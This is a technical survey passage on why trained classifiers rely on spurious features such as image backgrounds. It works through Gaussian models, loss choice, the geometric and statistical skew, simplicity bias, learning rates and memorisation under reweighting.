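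Even when balancing the groups removes the spurious weight, the resulting classifier has a higher error than a specialist for each group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares two groups of examples in which the spurious feature has opposite signs. A specialist classifier for one group uses the weights (μ_s, μ_c), and a specialist for the other uses (−μ_s, μ_c). Both have the same error, which is 0.08 with unit means and noise. In the same setting, a single linear classifier for a balanced mixture ignores the spurious feature and has an error of 0.16 on both groups. The specialists do better because the spurious feature is still informative when the direction of its correlation is known.

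### Unlimited examples from few environments

Unlimited data can mean unlimited examples or unlimited environments, and the two can lead to different results. Suppose each environment has θ = 1 or θ = −1 with equal probability. The average of θ across all possible environments is zero, so a learner that saw all of them would ignore the background. But the average over D randomly chosen environments typically differs from zero by about 1/√D, and adding examples from the same environments does not change it. With four environments, the average is typically about 0.5 in size, which gives a relative weight of 0.29 when all other quantities are 1. With a hundred environments, the average is typically about 0.1 and the relative weight is 0.05.

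*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) analyses a richer version of this problem, with camera traps as one application. In its Gaussian regression model, each camera has a habitat, which helps predict the species at every camera, and incidental scenery, such as whether there are two trees or three. Habitat and scenery are independent across all possible cameras. With only a few cameras, however, each habitat comes with particular scenery, so a learner can use the scenery to infer the habitat, but this doesn't work at a new camera.

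They assume unlimited pictures per camera and fewer cameras than camera-specific features. On average, the extra squared loss of least squares on new cameras is then at least γ²(1 − D/p) times the best possible predictor's loss from noise in the habitat features. Here D is the number of cameras, p is the number of camera-specific features, and γ² is the variance of those features between cameras divided by their variance within one camera. In their simulations γ² is 10 and p is 505, so with 100 cameras the extra loss is at least eight times the best predictor's loss from that noise. The bound falls only linearly as D grows, and the measured error also fell slowly in simulations with 100,000 examples.

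Gao and colleagues propose randomising the scenery while keeping the habitat unchanged. This sets the average correlation to zero by construction, and they prove that least squares then gives the scenery no weight. To test this on real camera-trap pictures from 243 training cameras, they cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They measured accuracy by macro F1, which combines missed and false detections and gives every species equal weight. On new cameras it rose from 30.2% to 34.7% with backgrounds from any camera, and to 36.5% with backgrounds only from cameras that had photographed the same species. The further gain fits the model, since the restricted version roughly preserves the habitat. The method requires someone to know in advance which part of the background to keep.

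*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also finds that the variety of environments matters more than the number of examples, though its task is to identify which features are stable, not just to minimise the average loss. In its synthetic data, raising a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased feature-selection accuracy from 20% to 100%. Going from 200 to 2,000 examples also helped, but with diminishing returns once diversity was high.

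### The choice of loss

In a single environment with a fixed θ, squared and logistic loss give weights that point in the same direction, so they give the same classifier. In the version with groups, the two losses can give very different classifiers.

Suppose 90% of animals stand on their usual background (p = 0.9). Let both features have unit means, let the core feature have σ_c = 1, and let the background be free of noise, so x_s is exactly +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Grass favours "cow" by 9 to 1, which adds log 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds, and sand subtracts the same amount. The log-odds are therefore

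log-odds = 2x_c + 2.20x_s

This is linear, so minimising the logistic loss recovers it exactly, with a relative spurious weight of 2.20/2 = 1.10. For a minority animal, the background slightly outweighs the average animal's shape, and the error is Q(1 − 1.10) = 0.54.

For the squared loss, mean(θ) is 0.8 and Var(θ) is 0.36, so the relative weight is 0.8/0.36 = 2.22, about twice as large. The minority error is Q(1 − 2.22) = 0.89.

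The two losses differ because the squared loss depends on the data only through averages, variances and covariances. It therefore gives the same weights as if the background were a Gaussian feature with mean ±0.8 and variance 0.36. A value of +1 would then favour "cow" by about 85 to 1, whereas grass in this example favours it by at most 9 to 1. The squared loss thus gives the background too much weight, which raises the average error as well. That error is 0.089 with the squared loss, 0.070 with the logistic loss and 0.159 for the core-only classifier.

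The gap depends strongly on how rare the exceptions are:

| Majority share p | Relative weight, logistic | Relative weight, squared | Minority error, logistic | Minority error, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.22 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 24.7 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The minority error exceeds one half when the majority's share is above about 81% with the squared loss and 88% with the logistic loss. Switching to the logistic loss lowers the minority error, but in this example it already yields the most accurate classifier possible on the training distribution, so getting the minority error below 0.54 requires accepting a higher average error.

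A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The label depends on shape, and colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in testing. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy rose towards 99% and its test accuracy fell to about 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. At p = 0.98, the Gaussian model with an equally accurate shape feature, a noiseless colour feature and the logistic loss gives 98% training accuracy and 22% test accuracy, a somewhat milder failure than in the simulation.

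### A regression example with a fixed spurious link

So far, the spurious feature has been unstable because θ varies. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which the link between the target and the spurious feature is the same in all training environments, and the weights still depend on the environment:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

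X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes X₂. The training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20.

They compare three regressions:

- From X₁ alone, the coefficient is 1 in every environment.
- From X₂ alone, the coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the environment.
- From both, the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, and both depend on the environment.

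X₁ predicts Y with error variance σ², and X₂ measures Y with error variance 1. The last pair of coefficients is the best combination of the two, which weights them in inverse proportion to these variances. The weight on X₂ divided by the weight on X₁ is therefore σ². The formula for the relative spurious weight gives the same ratio when σ_c² = σ² and everything else is 1. ERM therefore relies more on the effect when there is more noise between the cause and the target.

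The coefficients on X₂ are 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 20/21 ≈ 0.95 in the two environments. If each supplies half the data, the pooled data have the same variances and covariances as a single environment with σ² = 15, so ERM gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/16 and X₂ a coefficient of 15/16. The coefficient on X₂ stays between 0.91 and 0.95 whatever the proportions.

In training, the ERM predictor has an expected squared loss of 0.94, compared with 15 for the causal predictor, which uses X₁ with a coefficient of 1. If a new environment changes only the noise σ², the ERM predictor has a loss of about 0.88 + 0.004σ² and the causal predictor has a loss of σ², so the ERM predictor is worse only when σ² is below about 0.88.

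Changes to X₂ itself are more dangerous. If σ² = 15 and X₂ becomes −Y plus noise, the ERM predictor's loss rises to about 110, while the causal predictor's stays at 15. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to X₂, including setting it to a million, which raises the ERM predictor's loss to nearly a trillion. If such changes are possible, a linear predictor's loss is bounded only if it gives X₂ no weight, and the causal predictor is the best linear predictor that does so. If only the noise level can change, and it never falls far, most users would prefer the ERM predictor.

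### When the spurious feature adds no information

If X₂ in the example is X₁ plus noise instead of Y plus noise, it correlates with Y only through X₁, and least squares with unlimited data gives it a coefficient of zero for every σ². Noise in the target therefore doesn't by itself lead ERM to use a spurious feature. The feature must also carry information about the part of the target that the core features don't predict.

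Bombari and Mondelli prove a version of this for finite data. They measure reliance on the spurious features by replacing an example's core features with unrelated ones, such as a truck in place of a boat, and keeping the background. They then take the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If the model's output does not depend on the background, this covariance is zero.

Without a penalty on the size of the weights, the least-squares estimate equals the true weights plus a term linear in the label noise. The true weights on the spurious features are zero and the noise term averages to zero, so the expected covariance is zero even with limited data, provided the data determine a unique solution. With a ridge penalty, which penalises the squared size of the weights, the expected covariance can be nonzero. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*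 (2026) reaches a matching conclusion in a Gaussian model with two features, where harm requires both a correlation in training and some regularisation.

Ahuja and colleagues extend the argument beyond linear models. ERM converges to the ideal predictor if the learner's set of possible predictors contains it and the expected label given all the features is the same in every environment. They compared the two cases on variants of Coloured MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In one variant, they selected images so that colour usually matched the digit's class, and left the labels correct. ERM then performed about as well as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to ignore the colour. In three others, colour carried extra information about a noisy label, and ERM did badly in the test environment regardless of the amount of data.

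In one of those three variants, a random event flips a quarter of the labels, and the colour usually indicates whether a label was flipped. Colour alone is only weakly related to the digit, but combined with the shape it predicts the label. In the test environment the colour code was reversed, and ERM's error was about 0.7, worse than guessing.

The good case requires the learner to observe the core feature exactly and to be able to represent its true relationship to the target. The first condition fails if X₂ is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, as above, but the learner sees X₁ only with measurement noise of variance τ². X₂ is then a second measurement of X₁, and its weight relative to the first is τ². The second condition fails if Y = X₁², X₂ = X₁² plus noise, and the model is linear. A symmetric X₁ is uncorrelated with its square, so the model puts all its weight on X₂, although X₁ determines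 Y completely. Both conditions are doubtful for photographs, where the learner has to work out an animal's shape from pixels. ERM may therefore use the grass even if human labels depend only on the animal.

### How large a reversal makes ERM fail

Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate how large the reversal has to be for the ERM classifier's error to exceed 0.975.

In their model, each training environment e has its own mean μ_e for the spurious features. The new environment's mean is a reversed combination of these, −Σ α_e μ_e, where the numbers α_e set the size of the reversal. With the variance of the spurious features equal to 1, the condition is

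Σ α_e ‖μ_e‖² ≥ ( ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM ) / (1 − γ)

The left side measures the strength of the reversed correlation. The terms on the right are what it has to overcome:

- ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² is half of the core feature's average contribution to the score, which still points the right way.
- β₀ is the constant in the score, log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the share of positive labels. It is zero when the classes are equally common.
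- σ_ERM is the standard deviation of the score.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, measures how poorly the pooled spurious weights suit the individual training environments. In each environment, their average contribution to the score must be at least 1 − γ times that of the best weights for that environment.

To see where 0.975 comes from, take an example with a positive label. The core feature contributes 2‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² to the average score, and the constant contributes at most |β₀|. By the definition of γ, the reversed spurious features contribute at most −2(1 − γ) Σ α_e ‖μ_e‖². If the condition holds, that is no higher than

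−( 2‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β₀| + 2σ_ERM )

The first two terms cancel the contributions of the core feature and the constant, leaving −2σ_ERM, so the average score is at least two standard deviations below zero. Since the score is Gaussian, it is negative with probability at least 0.977, and for positive labels every negative score is a mistake. The same argument works for negative labels.

The proof requires the α_e to be nonnegative, a condition missing from the theorem. The core weights also stay fixed at their core-only values, 2μ_c/σ_c², while ERM fits the spurious weights. With a single training environment, this makes no difference because ERM would give the same core weights.

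The condition requires more than a change of sign. In the worked example with μ_c = 1, μ_s = 2 and unit noise, the best weights for θ = 1 are (2, 4), so σ_ERM = √20 ≈ 4.47. The condition becomes 4α ≥ 1 + 4.47, or α ≥ 1.37, so the correlation must reverse and become at least 37% stronger. A plain reversal (α = 1) gives an error of 0.910. With unit noise and a core mean of 1, a plain reversal meets the condition only if the spurious mean is at least 2.54. If the two features are equally strong, a plain reversal gives an error of exactly one half.

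Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to meet when there are many more spurious features than core features. The left side grows in proportion to the number of spurious features, whereas σ_ERM grows only with the square root of that number. For example, suppose there is one training environment with 100 spurious and 10 core features, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For a plain reversal, the left side is 100, the right side is about 31, and the error is practically 1.

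They also expect γ to be close to zero when the environments' means come from a common Gaussian distribution. That seems too optimistic unless the means are nearly the same. By their approximation, the pooled weights follow the part of the mean that all environments share, so 1 − γ is roughly the ratio of that part's squared length to the squared length of a typical μ_e. If half of a typical μ_e's squared length comes from the part specific to its environment, γ is about one half and the required reversal doubles. If the training values are θ = 1 and θ = −1 in equal shares, ERM gives the spurious feature no weight, so no permitted value of γ satisfies the definition and the theorem does not apply.

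## Why training relies on the spurious feature even when the core feature suffices

With unlimited data and a noiseless core feature, the ideal weight on the spurious feature is zero. Yet trained classifiers often use the background of an image even when the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reproduced this failure with a linear classifier trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, which were enough to separate the training digits perfectly, and then added one spurious feature. The more strongly this feature was correlated with the label in training, the lower the accuracy fell when they reversed the correlation.

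### Tasks that ought to be easy

To rule out the obvious explanations, Nagarajan and colleagues consider only tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core features determine the label exactly in every environment. This excludes noisy core features, which make the spurious feature useful even to an ideal classifier.
- The core features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, unfamiliar shapes could cause errors. Suppose every animal with x_c above −0.5 is a cow, but all training animals lie at ±2 or ±3. The learned boundary is then at 0, and a cow at −0.4 falls on the wrong side.
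- Once the label is fixed, the core and spurious features are independent. Without this condition, x_c + x_s could equal y for every training example, and a classifier would have good reason to use the sum.
- There is one spurious feature, and in training it takes only the values +B and −B. This excludes cases where hundreds of weak spurious features add up to a nearly perfect predictor.
- The classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs. Suppose instead that one input were x_c + x_s, with x_c = ±1 and x_s = ±0.5. That input would always have the right sign, so a classifier would use it and pick up x_s along the way.

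The fourth condition rules out a Gaussian spurious feature. The first also rules out a Gaussian core feature, because any Gaussian noise would put some cows on the camel side. These tasks are therefore close to the version of the model with groups, but with no noise in the background and limited noise in the shape. Giving up Gaussian features lets Nagarajan and colleagues study what training does when noise in the core feature cannot explain reliance on the spurious one.

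### The geometric skew

Many linear classifiers can separate the same training data. The *max-margin classifier* is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point. Among separating classifiers scaled so that y × score is at least 1 for every training example, it has the smallest *norm*, which is the length of the weight vector. *Gradient descent*, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data with the logistic loss, it converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier if it runs for long enough.

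The simplest easy task has only four kinds of example. The core feature is x_c = y, and the background is x_s = y with probability p and x_s = −y otherwise. A classifier needs w_c + w_s ≥ 1 to fit the majority and w_c − w_s ≥ 1 to fit the minority. If the training data contain some minority examples, the max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that satisfy both constraints, which are (1, 0) for any p, even 0.99.

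Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of training examples on two sets of real images, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They do not explain why, but suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder examples.

A made-up example with one core feature shows why this matters. Suppose x_c is positive for every cow and negative for every camel, but some animals are close to zero. The hardest animal in the large majority has y × x_c = 0.1, and the hardest in the small minority has y × x_c = 0.5. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10 to fit everything, although a weight of 2 would be enough for the minority. With the background included, the conditions are

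0.1w_c + w_s ≥ 1 (hardest majority animal)

0.5w_c − w_s ≥ 1 (hardest minority animal)

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w_c = 3.33 and w_s = 0.67, with a norm of 3.4 instead of 10. The background helps with the hard majority animals, and the minority is easy enough to fit despite it. A new cow on sand scores 3.33x_c − 0.67, so the classifier calls it a camel if x_c is below 0.2, while a classifier that used only shape would get every such cow right.

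Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference between the two norms the *geometric skew*. Let N_all be the smallest norm of core weights that fit all the training examples, N_min the smallest norm that fits the minority, and κ = N_min/N_all. In the example, κ is 2/10 = 0.2. For B = 1, their Theorem 1 states informally that the max-margin classifier's spurious weight satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1

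The lower bound comes from comparing two norms. Take the core weights that fit the minority, double them, and add a spurious weight of 1. Each minority example then has y × score of at least 2 − 1 = 1. Each majority example also has at least 1, provided the core weights put none of them on the wrong side. This classifier has norm √(1 + 4N_min²), and the max-margin classifier's norm cannot be larger. On the other hand, if the spurious weight is w_s < 1, the core weights must supply at least 1 − w_s on every example, which takes a norm of at least (1 − w_s)N_all. Together these give

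w_s ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4N_min²) / N_all

When the norms are large, the right side is about 1 − 2κ, which is tighter than the published bound. In the example, the true spurious weight is 0.67, this bound is 0.59, and the published bound is 0.11.

The upper bound holds because the core weights must overcome the background on minority examples. To do so, they need a norm of at least (1 + w_s)N_min, which cannot exceed N_all.

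As the minority shrinks, κ tends to 0 and the spurious weight is at least about 1. Reversing the background then lowers a majority example's y × score by at least about 2, so an example with a value of 1 in training drops to about −1 or lower and is misclassified. As the correlation disappears and the groups become equally large, κ tends to 1 and the upper bound forces the spurious weight to 0. The theorem is less informative between these extremes. At κ = 0.5, for example, it allows any spurious weight up to 1.

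### The statistical skew

In the four-point dataset, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. If all weights start at zero, every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average of y × x. This average is 1 for the core feature and 2p − 1 for the background. With p = 0.9, the relative spurious weight after the first step is 0.8.

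The first step works the same way with Gaussian features. For scalar features in one environment, the averages are μ_c and θμ_s, so the relative spurious weight starts at θμ_s/μ_c, however small the noise in the core feature. The noise affects only later steps.

How fast the weight then falls depends on the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the four-point case exactly for the exponential loss, exp(−y × score), which behaves much like the logistic loss. For very small steps, the weights are given by

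w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Here t is the learning rate (the size of each step) multiplied by the number of steps. The table shows the relative spurious weight calculated from these equations.

| Majority share p | First step | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
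| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps. The spurious weight rises throughout training towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. It becomes smaller relative to the core weight only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t. This growth is slow because the size of each step is proportional to the remaining loss, which shrinks as the scores grow.

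Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect the *statistical skew*. Their Theorem 2 extends it to any easy task in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, so that there is no geometric skew:

Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ w_s B / |⟨w_c, x_c⟩| ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t )

The middle term compares the background's contribution to the score with the shape's. Ω and O mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors once t is large. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p, so the background's influence takes longer to fade when the correlation is stronger.

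This skew reduces the margin but does not by itself cause an error on any of the four points. With the first-step weights (1, 0.8), a majority example has y × score = 1.8. Reversing its background lowers this to 0.2, which is still correct. A mistake requires a reversed background more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong as in training, and by t = 1,000 it would have to be 5.8 times as strong. A harder shape could also cause a mistake. With the first-step weights, a cow with x_c = 0.5 on ordinary sand gets a negative score.

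### Experiments on the two skews

In the most direct test of the geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from height, weight, habits and other features. Trained on the original data, it classified every test example correctly and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then selected training examples so that public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The weight on public transport rose from 0.008 to 0.12 of the total norm, and accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. They also checked that the norm needed to fit the other features grows with the size of the dataset, as their explanation requires.

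To test neural networks, they added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the colours matched the class in half of the training images. A ResNet, a common type of image network, lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy when this link no longer held. They attribute the loss to the geometric skew, because a network's weights have to move farther from their starting values to fit more photographs. That distance is a stand-in for the norm in the theorem, so the evidence is weaker than for the linear classifier.

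In another test, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, so colour had no link with the label. Only about 20 of the 18,000 pictures were green. When every test picture was green, accuracy dropped by at least 20 points, a failure that checking for links between colour and label would not have revealed. They attribute the drop to each tinted picture containing a strong copy of the image in one colour channel and a weak copy in the other. Subtracting one channel from the other gives a normal picture for blue examples and a negative for green ones. A pattern in this difference therefore predicts the label for nearly all the training data but misleads on green pictures. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green.

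A further experiment breaks the condition that the features arrive separately. It added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points. When that channel contained only the line, brightening it did not reduce accuracy. The network had evidently been using the faint copy of the photograph in that channel, and could not do so without also responding to the line.

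To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of 30,000 digits both backgrounds, which made 60,000 training images with no correlation between background and label. They then added copies of the majority images until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies do not change which separating classifier has the smallest norm, so any difference in the result must come from the course of training. Networks trained with the copies were more vulnerable to changes in the background's strength and its link with the label. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 had the same outcome, but even the network trained without copies was not fully robust, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

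A popular remedy is to repeat minority examples until the groups are balanced. This removes the statistical skew but, by the same reasoning, leaves the geometric skew unchanged.

### Earlier explanations: simple features and large margins

Other researchers had already investigated whether networks rely on spurious features because training favours simple ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Shah and colleagues (2020). In their images, one class showed a handwritten 0 joined to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car, and the other showed a 1 joined to a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change its predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and combining several networks did not help.

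Unlike in the easy tasks, the simple feature in this experiment was perfectly predictive, so there was no minority to fit, and the photograph was harder to read than the digit. Average training loss does not penalise a network that uses only the digit. The result shows which of two sufficient features a network learns to use, but it does not explain why a classifier would rely on a feature that is sometimes wrong.

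Gradient descent's preference for the digit also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the experiment with different activation functions, the non-linear functions applied inside a network's layers. With the usual activation function, the network relied mostly on the digit. Tuning the activation function could shift the preference towards either the digit or the photograph, though accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs.

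Which feature a network relies on also depends on the amount of data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A complex rule takes longer to write down than a simple one but may leave fewer exceptions to list. With few examples, a simple shortcut plus its exceptions is the shorter description. The list of exceptions grows with the data, until the complex rule gives the shorter description overall. They found that networks moved between features in the predicted order. However, more data can make a network less robust if the complex feature is unreliable.

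Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) proposed *gradient starvation*, in which features learned early hinder the learning of others. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + exp(y × score)). This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and below 0.01 once y × score reaches 5. If the background brings most cow images to that point, they contribute little to learning shape. They also proposed a penalty on the squared score, which keeps confident examples contributing to the gradient.

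Puli and colleagues (2023) attributed reliance on the shortcut to the preference for large margins. In linear networks trained with the logistic loss, they traced the excess weight on the shortcut to the max-margin solution. They too proposed controlling the size of the scores. Their explanation overlaps with the one based on geometric skew.

### Large learning rates

The formulas above all assume a very small learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates can considerably reduce reliance on the spurious feature. They trained each network until it classified every training example correctly, then tested it on data in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the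 learning rates they tried. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

| Data and network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digit and photograph pairs, ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

The pairs are a ten-class version of the experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of training examples. The gains were much larger for the deep networks than for the small fully connected one. All of these networks fitted their training data perfectly, so the difference did not show in training accuracy.

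Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect through confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the colour and gets the minority wrong. Large steps make its scores grow quickly while it is still doing this. The logistic loss grows in proportion to a wrong score but shrinks exponentially with a right one, so the minority comes to dominate the total loss. If the minority is 2.5% of examples, as in their Coloured MNIST data, and the network follows colour, the minority accounts for about 10% of the loss when scores are ±1 and 95% when they are ±5. The next steps mostly correct the minority, which pushes the network away from colour.

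In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, the largest share of the loss that the exceptions ever reached strongly predicted test accuracy. This is a correlation, and they say they do not have a complete explanation for it. They can rule out the simpler explanation that a larger learning rate helps only by covering more training time in the same number of steps, as it does in the four-point dataset. If that were the only reason, networks with small learning rates would catch up when trained for longer, but their test accuracy hardly changed after they had fitted the training data.

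Puli and colleagues guessed that large learning rates help by keeping the classifier away from the max-margin solution, which should make the losses on majority and minority examples more similar. But on two datasets, Barsbey and colleagues found that these losses were more similar with small learning rates than with large ones.

### Training dynamics on Gaussian data

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse linear networks trained with the squared loss on data from several Gaussian clusters. They show that these networks learn each direction in the data at a rate equal to the average noise variance plus a term that grows with the size of the clusters lying in that direction.

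When the model with groups has unit means and noise variance σ² in both features, the two directions are the sum and the difference of the features. Training learns the sum at rate σ² + 2p and the difference at rate σ² + 2(1 − p), so with p = 0.9 and very little noise, it learns the sum nine times as fast. The sum is enough to classify the majority, but it is zero for the average minority animal, so fitting the minority depends on the difference.

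Under the squared loss, this early reliance on the spurious feature fades quickly. Without noise, the relative spurious weight falls from 0.8 at the first step to 0.07 at t = 10 and below 0.01 at t = 20, whereas under the exponential loss it is still 0.46 at t = 10. The very slow decay in Theorem 2 therefore comes from losses like the exponential and the logistic, not from gradient descent in general.

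Lim and colleagues also show that noise within clusters can let the shortcut keep extra influence after training has converged. This is the same effect as in the formula for ideal weights, so it does not explain reliance on the shortcut when the core feature is perfect. But it limits what controlling the margin can achieve, because as the penalty on the size of the scores becomes very strong, the classifier approaches the squared-loss classifier, which still relies on the shortcut when the features are noisy.

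*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a hidden layer, using data made of fixed core and spurious patterns plus Gaussian noise. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model. The spurious pattern's contribution to the output grows in proportion to both the pattern's squared length and the number of examples where it agrees with the label minus the number where it disagrees. With equally strong patterns and p = 0.9, the spurious pattern's contribution is 0.8 times the core pattern's, the same ratio as after the first step in the four-point dataset.

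They also prove that, somewhat later in training, the core pattern's contribution on majority examples is at most about √2 R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios σ/‖μ‖ of the spurious and core patterns. If the spurious pattern is much cleaner than the core pattern, the network relies almost entirely on it. If the core pattern is noiseless, R_c is zero and the bound imposes no limit, so this result does not resolve the original puzzle either.

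In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that training can fail even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Their data are strings of +1s and −1s rather than Gaussian. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule called XOR that no linear classifier can compute. The third entry agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. They train a network with one hidden layer by *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples.

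The weights on the third entry grow exponentially from the start. The weights on the XOR rule also grow, but the gradient driving them is much smaller. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples contribute almost no gradient, and the network nearly stops learning the rule. If λ is small enough, majority accuracy tends to 100% and minority accuracy to 0% as the strings get longer. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the rule if the third entry were uninformative.

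With more exceptions, the network can still learn the rule. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the weight on the rule grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the rule and classified both groups correctly, though it also kept the shortcut in a separate set of hidden units.

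## How memorising a minority favours the spurious feature

If cows on sand are rare in the training data, *reweighting* can make each of them count for more. It divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups contribute equally to the total. Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that reweighting stops working in *overparameterised* models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example.

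The experiments used two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier has to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond men are the rarest group. In Waterbirds, the rarest group is waterbirds on land. The CelebA models were networks of different widths. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on 1 to 10,000 random features, which were computed from the output of a fixed pretrained network. The table gives worst-group errors with reweighting.

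| Data | Best model, training error | Best model, test error | Models that fit all training examples, test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The best CelebA model was the narrowest network, and the best Waterbirds model had 90 random features. Average test error, however, was lower for large models.

Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, even though the average error fell to 4.6% and 4.2% respectively. So ERM fails in small models too, and large models do harm by making reweighting ineffective. In slides by Sagawa and colleagues, a Waterbirds classifier with an average error of 3% misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land and 40% of waterbirds on land.

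### What memorisation means

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues add *noise features* to the Gaussian model with groups. The core and spurious features are single numbers with means y and a respectively, where a is the spurious attribute. Each example also has N noise features that carry no information about the label. These are independent Gaussians, each with mean zero and variance σ_n²/N.

When N is large, the squared length of an example's noise vector is close to σ_n², while the dot product of two examples' noise vectors is typically about σ_n²/√N. The vectors are therefore almost perpendicular when there are far more noise features than training examples.

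The trained weights on the noise features are a combination of the training examples' noise vectors:

w_noise = α₁ × (noise vector of example 1) + α₂ × (noise vector of example 2) + …

The term with α_i changes the score of example i by about α_i σ_n² and has almost no effect on the score of any other example, including new ones. Sagawa and colleagues say that a classifier *memorises* example i if |α_i| ≥ γ²/σ_n², where γ is a constant, and their main proof uses γ² = 0.9. Since a separating classifier needs y × score to be at least 1, a memorised example gets at least 90% of the required score from its own noise vector.

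How strongly training favours memorisation depends on two numbers, the *majority fraction* p and the *spurious-to-core information ratio* σ_c²/σ_s². The ratio is high when the background is a less noisy signal than the shape.

### Why the cheapest fit uses the background

With enough noise features, some linear classifier separates the training data. Logistic regression then converges to the max-margin classifier, either through gradient descent or a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero. Reweighting or copying examples does not change which separating classifier has the smallest norm, so it does not change the final classifier.

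The cost of memorisation is easy to work out if the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular. Let m_i be the part of y × score that example i gets from its core and spurious features. If m_i is below 1, the noise vector has to supply the shortfall, which adds (1 − m_i)²/σ_n² to the squared norm. The max-margin classifier therefore minimises

w_c² + w_s² + (1/σ_n²) × Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)²

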